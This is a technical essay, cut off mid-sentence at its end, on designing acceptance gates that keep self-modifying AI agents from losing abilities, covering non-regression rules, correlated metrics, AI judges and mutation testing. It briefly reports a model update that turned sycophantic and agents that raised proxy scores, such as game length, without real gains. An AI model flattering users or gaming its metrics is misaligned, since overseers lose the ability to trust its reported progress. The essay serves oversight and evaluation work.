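The rule with one target and several protected metrics comes from older fields. In a clinical trial, a drug has to be both effective and safe. Technology companies run *A/B tests*, in which some users get the new version of a product and others keep the old one. Schultzberg and colleagues describe a test of a feature meant to increase the minutes people spend playing music. Podcast minutes serve as a "guardrail" and may fall by no more than a set margin, so that the feature can't succeed just by drawing listeners away from podcasts.

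Evidence-Governed Evolution, the framework that *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* sets out, adapts this approach to self-modifying agents. A candidate has to meet three conditions:

- at least one target improves on the incumbent by δ or more;
- every protected ability stays within its margin ε of a *reference version*, a fixed earlier version of the agent;
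- every mandatory check passes.

The fixed reference is meant to stop small tolerated losses from adding up over many versions. The mandatory checks cover things such as which tools the agent may use, which data it may read, how many resources it may use and whether a person has approved the change. Failing any check blocks the candidate, whatever its scores. The framework recommends such checks for rare disasters, which an average can hide. One catastrophic error in 1,000 tasks lowers the pass rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

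The first condition requires only one target to improve, so the others may fall without limit unless the developers also list them as protected. If coding and retrieval were both targets and neither was protected, candidate A would pass despite losing four points on retrieval. Spotify avoids this by also monitoring every success metric for deterioration. Evidence-Governed Evolution allows the same solution, since a metric can be both a target and protected, with a separate test for each role. The paper tests the statistics in simulations but does not run the rule on a real agent.

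*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent that used a gate of this type. The agent produced a new version of itself that scored 0.944 on held-in tasks, against the incumbent's 0.927, and matched the incumbent's perfect score on held-out tasks. The rule in Self-Harness would have accepted the new version, but this gate rejected it because it cost 2.02 times as much to run, above the limit of 1.5 times that the team had set before seeing the scores. A team with a larger budget might have preferred the better scores. The evaluation took 57 minutes and cost $8.22.

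When several candidates pass, the gate needs a rule for choosing between them. *RRSI* (2026) describes a gate that first rejects any candidate below a minimum level of performance, whatever its other merits. A candidate that uses more compute must then show a larger gain, and one whose gain is within the noise must use less compute or be structurally new. The gate accepts the highest-scoring candidate that remains, or keeps the current version if none does.

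*AgentX* (2026) makes the opposite choice for an industrial recommendation service, where AI agents propose changes and test them on live users. The system combines several business objectives into one weighted score. A severe drop in a single guardrail metric blocks a change, but a moderate drop sends it to review, where a large enough gain can still get it accepted. *AgentX* argues that a service with many noisy metrics would reject good changes by chance if a drop in any one metric could block them.

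That is a fair objection to vetoes with no margin. Weighting also makes more sense here than for most agents, because a company can express many of its objectives as long-term value. A harmful request that an agent should have refused can't be measured in a comparable unit. AgentX itself is stricter when it rewrites its own agents' instructions. A new version has to beat the old one by a set amount on the same tasks and pass a safety check.

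Developers sometimes combine a weighted score with a minimum for one metric, but the minimum protects only that metric. AgentX marks code this way in some of its tests. It rates each patch out of 5 on five qualities, and requires a weighted average of at least 4 and at least 4 for correctness. Safety, which here means that new behaviour stays off by default, carries a tenth of the weight, so a patch with the lowest possible mark for safety would pass if it had full marks elsewhere.

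### The Two-Gate rule

The rules so far protect separate abilities. The Two-Gate rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is instead meant to raise the average result over all the tasks users bring. It requires a minimum gain on tasks the current version fails and limits the change on tasks that version already solves.

Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate and J the average result, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any change in J is the sum of two parts:

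J(new) − J(old) = L + (1 − Z) · r

L is the contribution from failed tasks, equal to the average gain on those tasks multiplied by Z. The average change on solved tasks is r. The rule requires L to be at least λ. It also requires the average size of the change on solved tasks, counting rises and falls alike, to be at most δ. In the worst case all of that change is loss, so r can't be lower than −δ, and

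J(new) − J(old) ≥ λ − (1 − Z)δ

The gain is certain to be positive if λ > (1 − Z)δ. If the incumbent fails 40% of its tasks and δ = 0.05, λ has to exceed 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Since L includes the factor Z, the average gain on the failed tasks has to exceed 0.03 / 0.4 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

For example, if the incumbent solves 600 of 1,000 tasks and fails 400, the rule lets a candidate lose up to 30 of the 600, so the candidate must repair more than 30 of the 400 failures. If the developers set λ at 0.05, it must repair at least 50, which guarantees a net gain of at least 20 tasks. In practice the gate uses estimates of these quantities, so the full rule adds a margin for error.

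The rule therefore guarantees a net gain but still allows some trading of one capability for another. A candidate that repairs 31 tasks and breaks 30 can satisfy the condition, although the non-regression rule would reject it if the 30 belonged to a separately tracked ability. Cai and colleagues say openly that their condition requires only that the gains outweigh the possible losses.

The losses can also fall on a single ability. If 60 of the 600 solved tasks are retrieval tasks, all 30 permitted losses could be among them, and the agent would lose half of the retrieval tasks it used to solve. In general, the average change for a group that makes up a share w of the solved tasks can be as large as δ/w, which here is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. If a group makes up less than 5% of the solved tasks, the agent could lose every task in it and still stay within the limit.

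Cai and colleagues offer a tighter version that limits the average change among the most affected tasks, for example the tenth of the solved tasks that changed most. If that average stays within 0.05, so does the average for any group that makes up at least a tenth of the solved tasks, and retrieval could lose at most 3 of its 60. The developers don't need to name the groups in advance. The drawback is that, in the worst case, the same precision takes about ten times as many tasks.

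The basic rule is also stricter than necessary, because it treats the whole allowance δ as lost even when a candidate has done almost no damage. Measured-margin, a second rule by Cai and colleagues, instead uses the measured loss and counts only falls on solved tasks. If that loss is 0.01, the contribution from failed tasks has to exceed 0.006 instead of 0.03, before any allowance for error. This helps most when the incumbent has few failures left to repair. But the rule still compares total gains with total losses, so it also permits trading one capability for another.

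### Whether to check each ability or only the total

Hamm and Zhang tested how often an agent would lose an ability under a rule based only on the total score. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, repeatedly rewrite its own prompt for six kinds of mathematical puzzle, such as long sums, greatest common divisors and simple geometry. They ran each rule 15 times, with 50 candidate prompts per run, then scored every accepted prompt on separate test questions.

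Two of the rules were based only on the average score. In 13 of their 30 runs, at least one ability fell more than 20 points below its starting level at some stage, while the average was higher than at the start. In one run, the first accepted edit raised the average from 39% to 61% but cut the geometry score from 29% to 8%. Three other rules also checked each ability, with a margin of five points, and none of their 45 runs had such a loss.

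In all 13 runs, later edits had repaired the damage by the end. A developer who tested only the final prompt would have found nothing wrong, but anyone using the agent in the meantime would have gotten worse results on geometry. The average rose less under the rules with checks (34 to 37 points) than under the rules without them (40 to 44 points). Hamm and Zhang picked puzzles that conflict with each other, and 66 of 100 proposed edits raised the average while lowering at least one ability by more than five points. An agent whose tasks have more in common would probably lose abilities less often.

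Blocking losses doesn't always slow an agent's improvement. *SAGE* (2026) describes a gate that compares versions task by task, counts a loss more heavily than a gain, and accepts an edit only when the gains are reliable. Across 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models, this gate reduced the rate at which accepted edits broke solved tasks in 19 and matched the usual gate in the other. Its final score was the highest in all 20. On the LiveMath benchmark, the rate of broken tasks fell from 36.5% to zero and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. Scores probably improved because later edits built on an undamaged agent. However, SAGE also requires stronger evidence of a gain, so the heavier penalty for losses may explain only part of the improvement.

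Hamm and Zhang recommend a rule based on the average when only overall quality matters. They recommend checking each ability separately when some of the metrics are safety tests, or when the tasks are so different that a gain on one can't make up for a large loss on another. The agent with four scores fits the second case, so its developers could make coding the target, let retrieval fall by up to a point, and allow no loss on refusals or format. If all four scores had come from similar coding tests, averaging them would have done little harm.

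## How correlated metrics hide a loss

The non-regression rule checks every metric separately, but this adds little protection if the metrics all respond to the same thing. For example, an agent that gets better at finishing its work in time will probably score higher on every coding test its developers track. That gain can outweigh the loss of a skill that matters only a little to each test, so no score falls.

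### A model with two abilities

Psychologists have long analysed test scores with a *factor model*, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few underlying abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies this model to language models and writes it as

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of test scores, f is the list of abilities (called factors), and L is the table of weights that link each test to each ability. e is whatever affects only one test, including error.

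For an acceptance gate, the changes between versions matter more than the scores themselves. With one general ability g, one specific ability s and no error, the score on a test with weights a and b changes by

Δx = a·Δg + b·Δs

Let g be the agent's reliability at finishing any kind of job, and s its skill at reading long documents. Suppose an update raises g by 2 and lowers s by 5. The developers have five coding tests with weights of 1 and 0.1, and could add a document test with weights of 0.5 and 0.9. The scores change as follows:

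- each coding test: 1 × 2 + 0.1 × (−5) = +1.5
- document test: 0.5 × 2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5

A gate with only the coding tests accepts the update. Its five passes are close to one piece of evidence, because the tests all weight the agent's abilities the same way, so if one score rises, they all do. When scores are noisy, five tests give a more reliable estimate than one, but they estimate the same mixture of abilities, in which document reading hardly counts.

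The weights also determine how large a loss can stay hidden. When g rises by 2, the coding scores fall only if s drops by more than 20, and adding fifty tests with the same weights wouldn't lower that limit. The document score falls once s drops by more than about 1.1. The gate has to check that score separately because the average of all six scores still rises by 0.67.

The "general ability" in this model is a statistical summary. It could reflect one mechanism in the agent or several that usually improve together.

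### How often a random update passes

Correlation also changes how many updates get through the gate. Consider a candidate whose true effect on each metric is equally likely to be a rise or a fall. If the effects on three metrics are independent, all three rise with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%. If each pair of effects has correlation ρ, the probability is

P(all three rise) = 1/8 + 3·arcsin(ρ) / (4π)

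with the arcsine in radians. For ρ = 0.9, arcsin(ρ) is about 1.12 and the probability is 39%.

The formula follows from a standard result for two metrics, which both rise with probability p = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). The chance that at least one of three metrics falls is 3/2 − 3p + q, where q is the chance that all three fall. By symmetry, q is also the chance that all three rise, so q = 1 − (3/2 − 3p + q). Solving for q gives the formula. There is no equally simple formula for ten metrics, but the probabilities can be calculated numerically:

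| Correlation between each pair | Three metrics all rise | Ten metrics all rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Ten metrics correlated at 0.9 let through more random updates than two independent metrics, which let through 25%.

A high pass rate is harmless if every ability that matters moves with the metrics, but it can hide losses in abilities that don't. Suppose an agent has three independent abilities and its developers measure only one of them, using three metrics with pairwise correlations of 0.9. The gate accepts 39% of random updates. In three quarters of those, at least one of the two unmeasured abilities has fallen, so 29% of all updates pass with a hidden loss. With one exact metric for each ability, the gate would accept only 12.5% of updates, none with a loss.

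These figures assume that the changes follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, so that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, but real updates may not fit this assumption. Suppose 19 updates in 20 make small, independent changes, while the twentieth shifts every metric together by about 13 times as much. The correlation across all updates is then about 0.9, but only about 14% of updates raise all three metrics. The message-format fault described earlier, which crashed most of an agent's runs, was one such rare, large shift. A few of these events can make metrics that usually move separately look nearly interchangeable.

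The calculation also leaves out measurement noise, which can make a gate reject good candidates.

### How closely benchmarks agree across models

Most evidence on correlated benchmarks comes from comparing different language models. A common method is *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Analysts first standardise each benchmark, giving it the same average and spread, so that none counts for more just because its scores vary more. If K benchmarks all correlate at r, the first component explains a share of the variance equal to

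(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to 19 models with published scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.87. If changes between versions were as closely correlated, a gate using three of these benchmarks would accept 38% of random updates.

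Part of that agreement comes from progress over time. The sample runs from Llama 2, released in 2023, to later reasoning models, and newer models tend to be better at everything. Much of the agreement remained after Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend for release date from each benchmark, though the first component's share fell to 77% and the average correlation to 0.71.

Krakauer also removed the first component and examined what was left. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were now negative, and the average across all ten was −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general ability. But most of that average follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so after its removal, each model's remaining scores had to add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to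 zero have an average correlation of −1/4, whatever they measure. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and short programs (0.53), which suggests that each pair shares something beyond the general ability.

A larger sample gives a similar result. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used factor analysis, which separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one. Across ten benchmarks and 156 models, a single factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a weight above 0.76 on it. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their weights, so every pair should correlate at about 0.58 or more.

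They also found an exception to the general pattern. Across at most ten models, scores on visual puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, although such a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

More varied tests reveal more factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks, standardised each task before the analysis, and settled on eight factors, including general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Their tasks include dialogue, summaries, legal questions and tests of social bias, and so cover a wider range than the ten benchmarks with a single factor.

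The number of factors also depends on the method. Maimon and colleagues added factors until these explained 85% of the variance, and they assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, which can spread one general ability over several factors. Similar data can therefore be described with either one factor or eight.

A test's subject is an unreliable guide to its factor. Maimon and colleagues found that two question-answering tests, GPQA and TriviaQA, fell under different factors, while a mathematics test shared a factor with a test of whether summaries are faithful.

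Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, report the highest figure. They tested ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, and one component explained 95.25% of the variance. They conclude that most of the tasks measure the same broad ability, but the method they describe doesn't support that conclusion. They standardised the columns of a table in which the rows were tasks and the columns were models. This gives every model's scores the same average and spread but leaves the tasks on their original scales. The first component can then be large because all the models find the same tasks easy or hard. For example, all ten models scored above 80% on one task and below 10% on another.

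The published scores confirm that the figure can't describe standardised tasks. After Berriche and colleagues corrected faults in the test procedures, AthenaBench's root-cause task correlated at only 0.30 with one of the SECURE tasks, and its mitigation task at only 0.21 with SecEval. When two standardised tasks correlate at r, a single component can explain at most 1 + r of their 2 units of variance. These four tasks would leave at least 1.49 of the 23 units unexplained, or about 6%, so no component could reach 95%. The figure shows that the same tasks are hard for the different models, but not whether a model that does well on one task also does well on another.

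Weak correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure different abilities either. Berriche and colleagues found that two tests of scoring software vulnerabilities ranked the ten models quite differently, mainly because the tests used different scoring rules.

### The case against component analysis

One of Kearns's two objections to using principal components as measures of ability is that the method leaves out error. It is equivalent to the factor model with the error term e set to zero, so a quirk of a single test can be mistaken for ability. Such quirks can have large effects. In the cybersecurity audit, one benchmark cut off each response at the first line break, before one model had finished reasoning and given its answer. Correcting this raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. In a principal component analysis of the original scores, the components would have had to account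 for that difference.

The other objection is that the first component largely tracks model size. Kearns collected the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score predictable from the model's number of weights, the average fell to 0.48 and some correlations became slightly negative. So size explains some of the correlation, but a moderate amount remains among models of similar size.

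The evidence for Kearns's alternative model is weaker. In an ordinary factor model of the same data, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns's model, which includes model size and rescales the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, had two large factors that accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns suggests that including size removed a factor that was standing in for it. But a version that rescaled the scores but left out size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling was probably responsible. Kearns's model also predicted performance on new tasks somewhat better than principal components did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

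Maimon and colleagues also prefer factor analysis. Across 13 models, the average of their eight factor scores correlated at 0.73 with human preferences, compared with 0.28 for a similar average of principal components. However, the plain average of the task scores reached 0.86, so this comparison is a poor reason to prefer either method.

For a self-modifying agent, the point about size matters more than the choice of method. Most such agents change only the harness and keep the same model, so model size and release date are the same for every version and can't make the scores of successive versions rise and fall together.

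### Different models and successive versions

A large model usually beats a small one at both coding and document search, so the two scores correlate strongly across models. But an edit that shortens the passages an agent retrieves, to leave more room for code, might improve coding and harm document search whichever model the agent uses. A strong correlation across models therefore doesn't rule out a trade between the two capabilities from one version of the same agent to the next.

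The factor model shows how the same tests can give both results. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and one specific ability, where the specific abilities vary independently of general ability and of one another. If V_g is the variance of general ability and V_s the variance of each specific ability, the correlation between two tests is

V_g / (V_g + V_s)

Models differ a lot in general ability. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across models, and each specific ability has one of 5, the correlation between two test scores is 400 / (400 + 25) = 0.94. An edit to a prompt might typically change general ability by 1 point and each specific ability by 2, so the correlation between changes in the two scores would be 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. With three such tests, 42% of random updates would pass all three at the first correlation and only 17% at the second. A developer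 who relied on the comparison of models would wrongly conclude that the tests were nearly interchangeable.

Conversely, two metrics may correlate weakly across models but move together across versions of the agent, because an edit to the program that runs it affects every task. Comparing models would then make the gate look more thorough than it is.

Few studies compare how several metrics change within one model, but Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared metrics across models in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They turned 40 language models into *reward models*, which score the answers of other models, and tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better answer in each pair. Across the 40 models, scores on several ordinary benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with RewardBench scores.

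They also followed a single model, Tulu 3, through its stages of training and made a reward model from each stage. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Stage | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 |
| After training on example answers | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
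| After training on problems with checkable answers | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 |

The first stage of training raised all four scores and the second lowered all four. The last stage raised safety by 1.2 points while the other three scores fell, so a gate that tracked only safety would have accepted it. These results come from one model with no repeated runs, and the 1.2-point rise may be noise. The overall score fell from 84.2 to 80.2 over two stages meant to improve the model, so a developer can't assume that each new version will be better at everything.

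In *No Second Run* (2026), two averages moved in opposite directions between saved versions of a model from a training run. The model's benchmark average before further training fell from 61.41 to 60.76, while its average after a short round of further training rose from 66.22 to 66.83. The later version would have failed a gate based on the first average but passed one based on the second. Both changes are small, but they show that a model's current scores may not reflect a difference in how well it responds to further training.

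*The Magic Correlations* (2026) holds model size constant and varies the mixture of training data. Among models with 240 million weights, many benchmark correlations were negative, especially between common-sense tests and other kinds, so a mixture that improved one ability often made another worse. Models with a billion weights had more positive correlations, particularly among science tests. Conflicts between abilities may therefore become less common as models grow, although both sizes are tiny by current standards. The models were trained separately on different data, so they are not successive versions of one agent.

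Scores can also diverge in self-modifying agents. In Hamm and Zhang's experiment, which used deliberately conflicting puzzles, most of the proposed edits raised the average score but lowered at least one ability. Across the published versions of SICA, even some pairs of coding scores showed almost no correlation.

Noise may have made the SICA correlations look weaker than they are. If half the variation in each metric is random, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. Developers measuring how their own metrics move together should therefore repeat the tests. They should also include rejected candidates, because an exact non-regression rule accepts no update that lowers a tracked metric, so a record of accepted updates alone would never show one metric rising while another fell.

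## Choosing metrics that detect different losses

An acceptance gate can only catch a loss that lowers one of its metrics. Developers should therefore decide what the agent must keep doing before they look for tests, rather than start with the benchmarks they happen to have. They can then use the scores of past versions to find overlapping metrics, merge the duplicates and fill the gaps. Finally, they can damage the agent on purpose and check that the scores fall.

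### Listing what the agent must keep doing

For a coding agent, the list might include fixing bugs, finding documents, refusing harmful requests, asking before it deletes files, and stating its confidence accurately. Each entry needs at least one metric. To measure calibration, for example, developers can collect the answers the agent called 80% certain and check whether about 80% of them are right.

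Cost and latency (how long the user waits) belong on the list because an agent can trade them against accuracy. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much lower latency. The company thought this was a good trade, but many users disagreed, and it reversed the change on April 7. The metrics had correctly detected both effects, but the company had accepted too large a loss of intelligence.

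A missing entry is harder to notice. On April 24, 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become *sycophantic*: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release:

| Check | What it covered |
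|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B tests | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage |
| Expert testers | General impressions of the model's behaviour |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it. A developer who had turned those rules into a list of metrics would have found the gap. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automatic tests and A/B tests looked good.

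The update had added a training reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, which OpenAI believes favoured agreeable answers. The A/B tests also counted thumbs, so the preference that helped cause the fault could also raise the score meant to check for it. More user ratings would probably not have helped, because a metric that an agent has trained on is poor at detecting the side effects of that training.

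### Signs of improvement without the ability

Some metrics rise whenever an agent changes, whether or not it gets better. *Artifact-to-Capability*, the board-game study with the misleading composite score, studied three kinds of self-modifying agent learning Gomoku, a game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. All three accumulated notes, skills or code that changed how they played, and all three improved on some score. Each also had a failure that these signs didn't reveal.

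Reflexion, an agent that writes itself a lesson after each game, found a good move in 8.0% of test positions without its lessons and in 9.2% to 10.3% with them. This pass rate is a product:

P(good move) = P(legal move) × P(good move, given that it is legal)

The share of moves that were legal rose from 50% to between 64% and 84%, but the share of those legal moves that were good fell from 16% to between 12% and 15%. Reflexion had learned to avoid occupied points but not to choose better among the free ones.

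Voyager, which builds a library of small programs, showed even stronger signs of improvement. Between its first round of learning and its last, its pass rate on 1,756 positions rose from 39% to 61%. The number of games in which it formed an "open four", a row of four stones with both ends free, rose from none to all 20 against the strongest opponent. It still lost every game. Each time, it could have won on its next move but blocked the opponent instead, because its control script checked for threats before it checked for wins. When the researchers removed one attacking skill, the agent won all 20 games.

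The third agent, a Darwin Gödel Machine, had its composite score rise while its wins fell from 19 to 9. The other eleven games reached the 200-move limit without a winner. The score included average game length, so longer games made up for the lost wins.

These are three cases from one simple game, so they can't show how common such failures are. But they show why the list needs a metric for the result users want, such as games won, as well as any metrics for the steps towards it. Splitting a metric into its parts, as with legal and good moves, can also reveal a loss that the total hides.

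### Finding metrics that overlap

Once every entry has a metric, developers can score past versions and rejected candidates on all of them. They should then correlate the changes in score, each measured from the incumbent that the candidate would have replaced. Correlating the scores themselves can mislead, because an agent that keeps improving tends to raise all of them. Here is an invented example with six successive versions:

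| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 46 | 48 | 54 | 56 | 62 |
| Document search | 50 | 51 | 56 | 57 | 62 | 63 |

The two rows of scores have a correlation of 0.95, but the changes after each edit have a correlation of −1. Coding changed by +6, +2, +6, +2 and +6, while search changed by +1, +5, +1, +5 and +1. Every edit that helped coding more than usual helped search less than usual. A developer who dropped one of the tests as a duplicate would no longer see that conflict.

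Noise usually makes correlations look weaker, but it can make them look stronger when two metrics come from the same runs, because one unlucky batch lowers both. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) demonstrates this with 96 comparisons at Netflix, where a short-term and a long-term metric came from the same users and so shared their random errors. The paper's correction subtracts an estimate of the shared error. For an agent, developers could estimate it by testing the current version repeatedly, since any difference between two runs of the same version is noise. A simpler solution is to compute the two metrics from separate runs.

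A short history of changes gives only rough estimates of correlation. With 20 changes, two unrelated metrics will show a correlation above 0.44 or below -0.44 about one time in twenty. Ten metrics form 45 pairs, so about two pairs would look related by chance.

The result also depends on which versions the developers compare. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports that a mathematics benchmark and a benchmark of reasoning puzzles had a correlation of −0.64 across 188 well-known language models, but about +0.5 across 4,576 models. Similarly, two metrics of an agent may have moved together only because its past edits were all of one kind. If the agent has edited only its prompts, the metrics may correlate differently when it starts to rewrite its tools.

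### The effective number of metrics

A single figure can summarise how much a set of metrics overlaps. If K standardised metrics have principal components with variances λ₁ to λ_K, the *effective number of metrics* is

(λ₁ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_K²)

It equals K when the metrics are all uncorrelated and 1 when they are all perfectly correlated. In the five-benchmark comparison by Krakauer, the components explained 90.0%, 6.6%, 1.9%, 0.9% and 0.6% of the variance. The shares add up to 1, so the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of their squares:

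1 / (0.900² + 0.066² + 0.019² + 0.009² + 0.006²) ≈ 1.2

Across those models, the five benchmarks therefore carried little more independent information than one.

Developers can calculate the effective number from the correlation table without finding the components. For K standardised metrics, the components' variances add up to K, and the squares of those variances add up to the sum of the squared entries in the table. The effective number is therefore K² divided by the sum of the squared entries. If three coding tests correlate with one another at 0.9 and a search test is uncorrelated with them, the table has four 1s on its diagonal, six entries of 0.9 and six zeros. The effective number is then 16 / (4 + 6 × 0.81), or about 1.8.

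This number, like the correlations it is calculated from, depends on which systems are compared. For twelve benchmarks, *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) found an effective number of 2.1 across 295 models but 4.8 across the better-performing half, which were closer to each other in general ability. Developers therefore need to calculate the number from versions of their own agent.

They also need a baseline for chance. Sha and Zhao give a formula for the effective number that K unrelated metrics would show over N observations:

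KN / (K + N)

Ten unrelated metrics scored on only 20 changes would come out at about 6.7 instead of ten, because chance correlations in a short history lower the figure.

The reverse error also occurs, because random variation can look like extra abilities. Sha and Zhao calculated an effective number of 29 from the individual tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. When they compared the components with those of shuffled data, only eight stood out, and only the first two were reasonably stable when they split the models into random halves.

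The clearest danger is a metric that is pure noise. Three coding tests that correlate at 0.9 have an effective number of 1.1. Adding a coin flip raises it to 1.8, the same as adding the search test did, because the coin flip is also uncorrelated with the other tests. But it detects no loss, and under the non-regression rule it would block good candidates at random.

Testing the same candidates twice exposes such a metric, since its changes in the first test won't predict its changes in the second. A low effective number is therefore a useful sign that a set is narrow, but a set with a high one may still be narrow.

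### Merging duplicates and filling gaps

Sha and Zhao recommend flagging any pair of benchmarks that correlates above 0.9, and adding a new benchmark only if its correlation with each existing one is below 0.7. They keep pairs with a strong negative correlation because these can reveal a trade between two abilities. These cut-offs come from comparisons of language models, so they are only a starting point for comparing versions of an agent.

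A high correlation between two tests is a reason to review them before deleting either. Sha and Zhao point out that two tests may measure different abilities that have only varied together so far. For example, refusing to write malware and refusing to reveal private data might move together through every edit until a change to the memory tool damages only the second. If both are on the list of things to preserve, the gate should check both.

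When two metrics do measure the same ability, averaging them is usually better than dropping one. If the errors in three coding scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 3 points, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 3 / √3, or 1.7 points. The gate then has one steadier coding metric instead of three noisy ones, each of which could fall by chance. With correlated errors the benefit is smaller. If each pair of errors correlates at r, the average of m metrics is as precise as the average of

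m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.5, three tests are worth only 1.5.

Developers who can't run every metric can build a smaller set by repeatedly adding the one that explains the most remaining variation. Wang found that seven of twelve benchmarks chosen this way covered 90% of the variance. But each standardised benchmark contributes 8.3% of the total, so a set that meets a 90% target could miss one benchmark's entire variation. That could be a serious omission if the benchmark were the only safety test, so developers should include the essential metrics first and use this method only to choose the rest. The method's advantage over random selection also shrinks as the set grows. With seven benchmarks, random sets preserved the ranking of models about as well.

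Any ability that still has no metric needs one, but a test on a new topic may not provide new information. A benchmark of how well models call software functions has 20 categories, but Sha and Zhao found that they fell into seven groups, with simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript in the same group. A new test is most useful when the agent can fail it for a reason that wouldn't make it fail the existing tests.

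### Metrics marked by the same AI judge

Many agent tests have no answer key, so developers ask another language model to judge the results. Two metrics with the same judge can share its errors, even if they have different names. If the judge prefers long answers and scores both helpfulness and accuracy, an update that makes the agent wordier may raise both scores while its answers become less accurate.

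A constant error does little harm here. If the judge always adds five points, the extra points cancel when the gate compares the candidate with the incumbent. But the comparison is skewed when an update changes something the judge is biased about, such as length.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the formula for averages the panel was worth

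9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

independent judges. On 51 pairs all nine were wrong, where independent judges would have been expected to produce less than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the average correlation stayed the same, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so the judges may share fewer errors on clear-cut tasks. But Kohli found an effective number of 2.0 on a different task too, choosing the better of two answers. An acceptance gate is safer if each important ability has at least one metric that doesn't depend on an AI judge. A program can check whether the code runs, whether a file still exists or whether a cited document contains the quoted sentence. People can mark a sample of the work that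 a program can't check.

### Planting faults to test the metrics

*Mutation testing*, a method from software engineering, can show how the metrics would respond to a kind of damage that hasn't occurred in any past version. Engineers deliberately introduce a small fault into a program, run its tests, and see whether any fail. The *mutation score* is the share of faults that the tests detect. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts the method to agents, with faults in the prompt, the tools, the choice of model and the *context*, the text available to the model at each step.

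To test a set of metrics, developers can plant at least one fault for every ability on their list. They run each damaged agent several times and compare the falls with the normal variation of the undamaged one. Suppose the undamaged agent's scores vary by up to four points and the faults change them as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| Planted fault | Bug fixing | New code | Document search | Refusals |
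|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the search tool | −3 | −1 | −31 | 0 |
| Cut the memory file by three quarters | −12 | −10 | −2 | +1 |
| Delete the instruction to refuse malware requests | +1 | 0 | 0 | −18 |
| Delete the instruction to ask before deleting files | +1 | 0 | +2 | −1 |

No metric responds to the last fault, so the developers need a test in which the agent has a reason to delete something. The two coding metrics respond to the same fault, which suggests that they overlap. A fifth metric that never fell would be either noise or a measure of something the faults didn't affect.

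Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults in ten systems where specialised agents pass requests to one another. They ran each test three times and counted a fault as detected if at least two runs differed from the normal behaviour. One set of tests imitated an ordinary task-success benchmark, with one request to reach each agent and one to use a tool. A larger set imitated a developer's quick check of everything within two hand-offs of the first agent. The table gives the share of detectable faults that changed either the outcome or the order of steps:

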